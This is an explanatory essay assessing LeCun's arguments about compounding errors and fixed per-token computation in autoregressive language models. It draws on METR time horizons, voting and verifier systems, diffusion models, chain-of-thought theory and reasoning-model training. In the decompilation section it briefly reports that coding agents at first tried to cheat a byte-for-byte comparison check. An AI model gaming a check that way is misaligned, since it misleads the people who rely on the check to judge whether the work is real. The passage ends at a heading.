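Most useful work allows revision, and its length in tokens is a poor measure of its difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It tests AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and see the results. METR estimates the human time for each task and fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance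 of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ord (2025) noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that these results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens, and it makes the time horizon a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 25% chance of success on a two-hour task and about 6% on a four-hour one. The horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third.

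People did better on long tasks than they would have if their risk of failure had stayed constant. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant risk, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he warned that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern.

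By February 2026 he had changed his mind about the agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another analyst's finding that a more flexible curve suits METR's data better:

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and λ sets the scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. As models improved, λ grew and k hardly changed.

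A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling risk, even if agents never recovered from mistakes. The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar prompts had the same effect in the previous section.

Horizons have grown quickly since March 2025, when they were about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during such a task, a 50% success rate implies about seven fatal errors per million tokens under LeCun's formula. Either the model makes very few mistakes or it repairs nearly all of them, and the difference doesn't matter for premise 4.

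An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant risk of failure would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes, but with k = 0.6, only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half. Ord reports that METR's own curve gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as this second kind of curve and fits the data slightly better. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much real work needs that level of reliability.

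The length of the horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But if METR's human workers as a group were faster or slower than typical by as much as individual workers differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

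### What METR's tasks leave out

Ord lists three ways in which the original tasks were easier than ordinary work: a program could score all of them, they involved no other agents, and they put few limits on resources. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

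In some fields, length may be the wrong measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded any benchmark on which, for most models, doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's original tasks, doubling the time raises those odds by roughly 80%. The exclusion makes sense because a horizon means little if length hardly affects success, but it removes the cases that least resemble LeCun's formula.

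*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those horizons directly, since Naam extrapolated them using a general benchmark index, and the companies may define a task differently. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a horizon of "27 hours" means a model can do three days of any office job.

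### Drift or guessing

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun also used compounding errors to explain hallucinations, the false statements that models make confidently. Arora and colleagues suspected that compounding errors caused hallucinations in GPT-2, and expected them mainly towards the end of a text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only on that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, therefore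 scores better than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is above a stated confidence level, such as 75%, and taking off three points for a mistake, so that guessing below that level loses points on average.

If drift causes hallucinations, they should be rare at the start of an answer and common later on, whereas if guessing causes them, they should occur even in one-word answers. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, each only five characters long, which leaves hardly any room for drift.

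Guessing therefore seems to explain isolated false facts better than drift does, and it has nothing to do with the order in which a model writes its words. Drift may still explain the errors that follow when a model invents a date and then builds a paragraph on it. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with faulty histories supports this, at least for models that answer without a chain of thought.

### Which curve fits which task

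The curve with exponent k can describe most of these results. The table shows the success rate at different lengths, with each length given as a multiple of the length at which the system succeeds half the time. The column for k = 2 shows a drop about as steep as a typical one in Hou and colleagues' data.

| Length | Cliff (k = 2) | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
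|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 99% | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 84% | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 6% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | almost 0% | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Long mechanical work done in a single pass without tools belongs in the cliff column. LeCun's formula underestimates accuracy on short answers of this kind and overestimates it on long ones. For software and research tasks that a program can score, the best estimate of k is about 0.6. Assuming a constant risk is a tolerable approximation near the task length where the success rate is 50%, but a poor one far from it. Factual questions don't belong in any column because their accuracy depends on how many obscure facts the answer contains. A long answer about well-known events can be less likely to contain an error than an answer that gives a single obscure date.

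These studies don't plot accuracy against length for novels, business strategies or research programmes. Doing so would require an agreed way to tell success from failure, and the judgement tasks in METR's update are only a first step towards that.

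## Checking, voting, search and revision

In most of the studies above, a system gets one attempt at a task, so one uncorrected error can make it fail. Developers can change this by running the model several times and taking a vote, by having a verifier reject bad answers, or by searching over partial solutions. These methods all work with an ordinary autoregressive model. A more radical option is a model that can revise tokens it has already written.

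### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a perfect verifier recognises a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that fails four times out of five will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 99% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent, since the same weights produce all of them. If a model always solves a fifth of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 0.2, but 20 attempts leave it at 20%. Real models fall between this case and full independence. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) relays OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the challenges in one attempt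 and 68.7% within four, whereas independent attempts with the same chance on every challenge would have solved 96%. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, but its failure rate after four attempts was still nearly 40 times what it would have been under the same assumptions.

Voting requires only a way to tell whether two answers are the same, not a verifier. The most common answer wins, so the correct answer can win even if the model gives it only 20% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. But if 30% of the model's attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will probably win, and adding more votes makes this more likely.

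Verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.2, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. More attempts don't improve this figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. With p = 0.01, only 17% of accepted answers are correct, so a verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be too unreliable for hard ones.

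The timing of the check also matters. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. All 100 will be right in only about one of every five billion attempts, so checking only at the end is impractical. If a verifier checks each step and the model redoes any wrong step until it is right, the task takes an average of 125 attempts at individual steps.

Search over partial solutions exploits this difference. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 proposed possible next operations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, and the program kept the five most promising positions. This solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought. In other tasks, it is hard to tell whether a partial solution is promising. A proof checker can confirm that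 a line follows from the previous ones, but not that it leads towards the theorem.

Miranda argues that if retries repair most errors, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, not between autoregressive models and some rival.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test of voting so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models succeeded with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), made every move of the 20-disk solution correctly. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning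 training, and used no tools.

MAKER uses fresh model calls for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The program collects at least three replies and continues until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call, so no prompt includes the long history of moves, which might cause errors.

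If a reply is correct with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the remaining risk by roughly the original error rate. The formula gives these chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

| Required lead | 0.1% error per reply | 1% error per reply |
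|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.9% | 99% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At a 0.1% error rate, raising the lead by one vote is enough for a task about a thousand times as long. But this holds only if each vote covers a small piece of the task. If each call made 1,000 moves and each move had a 1% error rate, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, and the whole task would cost at least 20,000 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

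Even here, errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move needed 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of replies above about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The team interprets length as a sign that the model has become confused.

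The puzzle is a very favourable case. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Under that strategy, each position has one correct next move, which makes votes easy to compare. Each call needs only the position of the disks and the last move from earlier calls. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right answers. A short conventional program solves the puzzle instantly.

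Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and say the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split up in this way. Their result still refutes one version of premise 4, because it shows that a system built from an autoregressive model can produce a very long and perfectly correct output despite a fixed error rate per step. The result does not show how often real work can be split into pieces this small.

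### Checks that a program can run

Much useful work has no known procedure, but its results can be tested automatically. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for such problems (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system keeps a collection of programs, asks Gemini models to propose changes to them, runs the new versions and scores the results. High-scoring programs go back into later prompts, while a bad proposal uses some computing time and is then discarded. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. People first had to write a scoring program for each problem. Proof checkers test mathematical proofs in a similar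 way.

Video games provided a more everyday example in 2026. Games ship as machine code. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the comparison gives an AI agent a pass-or-fail result, so the agent can keep trying for hours without supervision. The instructions in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* tell the agent to take one function at a time, save every match, and move on after ten attempts without progress.

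On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its administrator, who wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, and that AI had broken the community side of the work. According to TechSpot, volunteers had put five or six years of work into many of the projects in the news, and AI finished the last part.

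One large project shows how much the check matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026) identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. After a month the agents' code ran but behaved wrongly, so Heumann added a byte-for-byte comparison with the original, which the agents at first tried to cheat. By October the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann estimates that this took 600 to 700 billion tokens.

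That many tokens would be absurd under LeCun's formula, but the formula doesn't apply to a process that discards failed attempts. Comparing bytes is still a limited check. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* points out that good source code should also look like something a developer of the period could plausibly have written.

### Checks that need judgement

No program can check a research plan against a correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

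The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

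The test may understate what models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. The human labels are an unreliable standard. Baig and colleagues put agreement among the researchers at only 53% before discussion.

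A weak judge severely limits the value of generating many candidates. If 16 proposals, one of them clearly the best, enter a four-round knockout tournament, a judge who is right 60% of the time picks the best one with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%, compared with 6% for a random choice. A judge who is right 77% of the time picks it with probability 35%. Real proposals would often be closer in quality than the pairs in TASTE, which would make them harder to judge. Asking the same model to judge each pair several times would help only if its mistakes varied between attempts.

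AI agents can make progress on research problems when the results are measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems in model behaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. LeCun could fairly say that voting and verification move the difficulty from writing an answer to recognising a good one. But that difficulty isn't specific to autoregressive models, since a planner that searches for the best output also needs a way to judge which output is best.

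### Attempts at a redesign

LeCun wrote that only a major redesign would fix compounding errors, and researchers have tried at least two. One is the diffusion language model. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write, the network starts with an answer that is all blanks, predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it assigns the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks remain. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

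In standard masked diffusion, the network never changes a token once it has filled in the blank, so an early mistake is as permanent as in an autoregressive model. In *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) let the program blank out finished tokens and fill them in again, and the text improved as they allowed more steps.

Diffusion models have performed respectably against autoregressive ones. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. In May 2025 Google compared its experimental Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model. The diffusion model scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (30.9% to 28.5%), but much lower on graduate-level science questions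 (40.4% to 56.5%). Its main advantage was speed. Later that year, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLaDA2.0* that they had converted autoregressive models into diffusion models with up to 100 billion weights, which suggests that a network can keep much of what it learned from next-token training when the way it generates text changes.

The other redesign, an energy-based model, gives a complete text a single number, called its energy, which is low for a good text and high for a bad one. Because it scores the text as a whole, it makes no sequence of commitments in which errors could compound. The drawback, as *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains, is that turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 20 tokens. An autoregressive model avoids this sum by normalising over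 one token at a time.

A system can search for a low-energy text without computing probabilities, but it still needs a way to propose texts. An autoregressive model is the obvious choice, and the energy function then acts as a verifier. Energy-based transformers, which Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid the problem by scoring candidates for the next token instead of whole texts. In small experiments, they improved faster with more data than ordinary transformers did, but they still write text one token at a time.

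Miranda plans to convert a pretrained language model into an energy-based one and compare the two at equal size, data and compute. Miranda suspects that the large companies have made autoregressive models work by spending enough to push the error rate down, which an academic group can't afford. The benchmark scores for diffusion models don't show whether a redesign was necessary, because LeCun's claim is about how accuracy changes with length. To test it, someone would have to train autoregressive and diffusion models on the same data and plot their success rates on longer and longer tasks.

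## Fixed computation per token and models trained to reason

LeCun's fifth premise is that a language model cannot do more computation for a harder question. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called the models' reasoning "very, very primitive" because they use the same amount of computation for every token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and it generates each new token by passing through all of them once. "Is 91 prime?" and "Does this program ever stop?" both have one-word answers, so the network does about the same work on each. But the first needs only a little arithmetic, while no method can answer the second for every program. LeCun pointed out that people spend more time on harder problems.

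A common estimate is that a model does two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active weight per token. Active weights are the ones used for a given token, and in many large models they are only some of the total. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. If the model answers in one token, that is all the work it does after reading the question. If it writes a 20,000-token chain of thought first, it does about 1.5 quadrillion operations, or 20,000 times as many.

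The estimate leaves out the computation for attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. A long prompt also adds computation, but the network processes prompt tokens in parallel, so the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps it can take. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and generating a 20,000-token chain of thought takes it through about 1.2 million layers in sequence.

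LeCun himself said that a model's computation is proportional to the number of tokens in its answer. Fixed computation per token therefore limits what a model can do in an answer of a given length. To show that it limits the model itself, he needs to explain why the model can't write more tokens before it answers.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a list of swaps, such as first with fourth and then second with fifth. A person finds the ball by following one swap at a time. A network that must answer immediately receives the whole list at once. In each layer, a position can use information from earlier positions, but only what the layer below has computed. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information can therefore pass through no more steps than the network has layers.

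The network can use fewer layers than there are swaps by combining each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on the task learn a scheme like this. Some of them first rule out half of the possible arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd.

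But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list and the number of layers doesn't, so this scheme fails on long enough lists. Theorists describe one pass through a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, as a circuit of fixed depth whose gates can take any number of inputs and compute their majority value. Such a circuit can track four cups through lists of every length, but most theorists believe that none can do so for five. Nobody has proved this, and the limits on transformers depend on it.

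These theoretical limits also concern lists of unlimited length. If a network had 100 layers and needed five for each round of combining swaps, it could complete 20 rounds, which is enough for a million swaps. So for tasks like this one, the theory does little to restrict large networks at the lengths people care about. For other problems, nobody knows how to combine the steps. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeat. For suitably chosen divisors, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings in order.

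*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that tracking a chess game from a list of moves, or the values of variables in a Python program, can require the same kind of computation as the cup game. It also proves that state-space models, an alternative to transformers, have the same limit, whereas older recurrent networks, which update a memory after every token, can solve the problem easily. Recurrent networks can also generate text autoregressively, so the limit comes from processing the input in parallel through a fixed number of layers and isn't an argument against autoregression itself.

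### What a chain of thought adds

Each token a model writes becomes input to the first layer, so the network can use all its layers again to build on it. In the cup game, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each pass has to apply only one swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generalises this to any circuit made of simple logic gates. Each token records the output of one gate, which the network computes by looking up the gate's two inputs and combining them. A transformer can therefore reproduce a circuit of T gates with a chain of about T tokens.

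Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute, for chains of different lengths. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the question, and the second column ignores constant factors.

| Length of the chain | Tokens if n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
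| No chain | 0 | Those within reach of a fixed-depth circuit |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Few more, if any |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Also the cup game and every other task that needs only a fixed number of memory states |
| A fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | All problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and most practical textbook algorithms run in it. If the chain of thought can be any length, a transformer can carry out any computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey these results and note that the result for chains of any length now covers the standard form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions needed an idealised version of attention.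 Merrill and Sabharwal also cautioned that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. If the number of steps grows as the square of the input's length, a 1,000-token question takes a million tokens.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers. The models had to predict one position in the final arrangement of five objects, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They mostly stayed at about 20% without a chain of thought but learned the task with one. To check whether the chain helped only by giving the models more examples to learn from, the researchers trained another group to predict all the intermediate arrangements without feeding them back as input. These models saw the same information but still did badly, which suggests that the models needed the extra steps and not just the extra training examples.

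He and colleagues studied what happens when the chain is taken away from models that already had one. They prove that replacing a chain with something that doesn't depend on its contents, such as a row of dots, limits accuracy to what a fixed-depth circuit could achieve. On one version of the cup game, that is no better than guessing. They then erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing them.

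Two caveats apply to the mathematics result. A finished chain usually contains the answer, so a model can copy the answer from shuffled sentences without following the argument. A model that has learned to reason first may also answer badly without a chain partly because it has had little practice at answering directly. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network already has the answer and the chain does not help produce it.

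These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the theorems to real trained models as a central challenge for the field. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce chains that still work on problems longer than those in the training data. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), however, transformers trained on the cup game using records of Python sessions succeeded only when the records revealed the state of the variables very often.

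### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning-trained model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned only to predict text, and repeated the following steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, and sample a group of solutions, for example 16.
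2. Let a program score each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on tests. A further reward goes to solutions that put the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
3. Compare each score with the average of its group.
4. Adjust the weights to make the tokens of better-than-average solutions more probable and those of worse-than-average solutions less probable.

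If r is the reward for one solution, the adjustment is proportional to its advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method makes every step in a right solution more likely, including any detours, because it doesn't score steps individually. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

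DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back to check its work. Both changes happened because longer solutions and solutions that included checking were right more often, even though DeepSeek hadn't rewarded length or checking.

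R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek had the model write many new solutions. It kept the best, mixed them with examples of other kinds of writing, and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so samples. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness.

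R1 generates more tokens for harder problems. On mathematics competitions from 2024, DeepSeek found that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. LeCun is right that each token takes the same amount of computation, but the total increases with the difficulty of the problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A model gets no reward for a solution it never produces. In 2025 this led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) summarises the main critical result, from Yue and colleagues. Reasoning-trained models did better than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often did better when each had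 many.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would have about a 99% chance of solving both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

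If this were the general pattern, it would indirectly support LeCun, because reinforcement learning could bring out only what imitation of human text had already put into the model. Wen and colleagues objected that a model given many attempts can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems on which its base model had failed in every attempt.

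The distinction between new ability and greater reliability also becomes less clear when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. Every step was within the base model's ability, but anyone who tested it on the whole problem would have concluded that it couldn't solve problems of that kind.

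Two theoretical papers examine when this kind of progress is possible. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that is rewarded only for its final answer. The transformer sees two chains of linked points in scrambled order, plus a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. The paper proves that if enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the transformer learns to follow the chain link by link and can then follow more links than it did in training. Without those easy examples, even exponentially long training barely changes its behaviour.

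Barzilai and colleagues identify the quantity that decides whether training strengthens a particular choice at a particular step:

ρ = P(final answer correct | the model makes this choice) / P(final answer correct | it makes another)

Training makes the choice more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. When the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the model finds the whole chain in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. But if a partly correct chain is no more likely to succeed than a wrong one, learning can take exponential time. If the base model is weak, a correct early step may even lower the chance of success, because the model can't yet complete the rest of the solution, and training then discourages that step.

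Yue and colleagues were therefore right that the base model matters, but it doesn't set a fixed limit. How far reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on whether developers can keep supplying problems that are only slightly beyond what the model can already do.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as evidence that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers used puzzles instead of ordinary mathematics questions because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The four puzzles were the Towers of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing with a small boat, and a task of rearranging stacked blocks. A simulator checked every move.

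"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the difficulty at which they failed. Then they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped.

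Alex Lawsen, who wrote a reply with Claude's help, objected that the test caused part of the collapse. Some of the river crossings had no solution, and the Apple team had counted these as failures. For the largest towers, the list of moves exceeded the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models that had failed the original task could write one.

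The objection that some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those cases. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable crossings, and the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The output limit explains less of the models' failure on the Tower of Hanoi. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, too many to write out within the limit of 64,000 tokens, but a tower of ten takes only 1,023, or roughly 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still had trouble at around eight disks.

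A model that can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi may still fail to list the moves, because the ten-disk puzzle takes about a thousand of them and a single mistake spoils the answer. With 99.9% accuracy per move, it would complete the puzzle only about 36% of the time. Fixed computation per token is an unlikely cause of these failures, because each move is easy and MAKER later solved the 20-disk puzzle with a small model. The models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard, which is more relevant to premise 5. A chain of thought lets a model spend more computation on a hard problem, but the model has to learn when to do so, and the models of early 2025 sometimes stopped too soon.

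### Loops inside the network

A model can also take more steps without writing anything down. A looped transformer sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before it picks a token. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights. It could use a different number of loops for each token, and it did better on reasoning tests when allowed more loops. Coconut, a method that came from Meta while LeCun was still there, feeds the network's final state directly back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word.

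According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any computation without randomness in at most as many loops as a chain of thought needs tokens. When the number of steps is small, the looped transformer can do more, because each loop updates every position in the text at once, while each step of a chain adds a single token. In the cup game, about ten loops could be enough to track 1,000 swaps, while the simplest chain of thought would write out 1,000 arrangements. A written chain has an advantage in tasks that benefit from random sampling, and people can read it.

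The premise about fixed layers doesn't hold for these designs, but they are still autoregressive because the model adds one token at a time to its input. They also give some support to LeCun's complaint that chain of thought is an inefficient way to reason. A model that has to write each intermediate result as a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on less than 17 bits at a time. But inefficiency means that reasoning takes more computation, and it doesn't establish that a model can't reach human-level intelligence.

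### The mathematics of 2026

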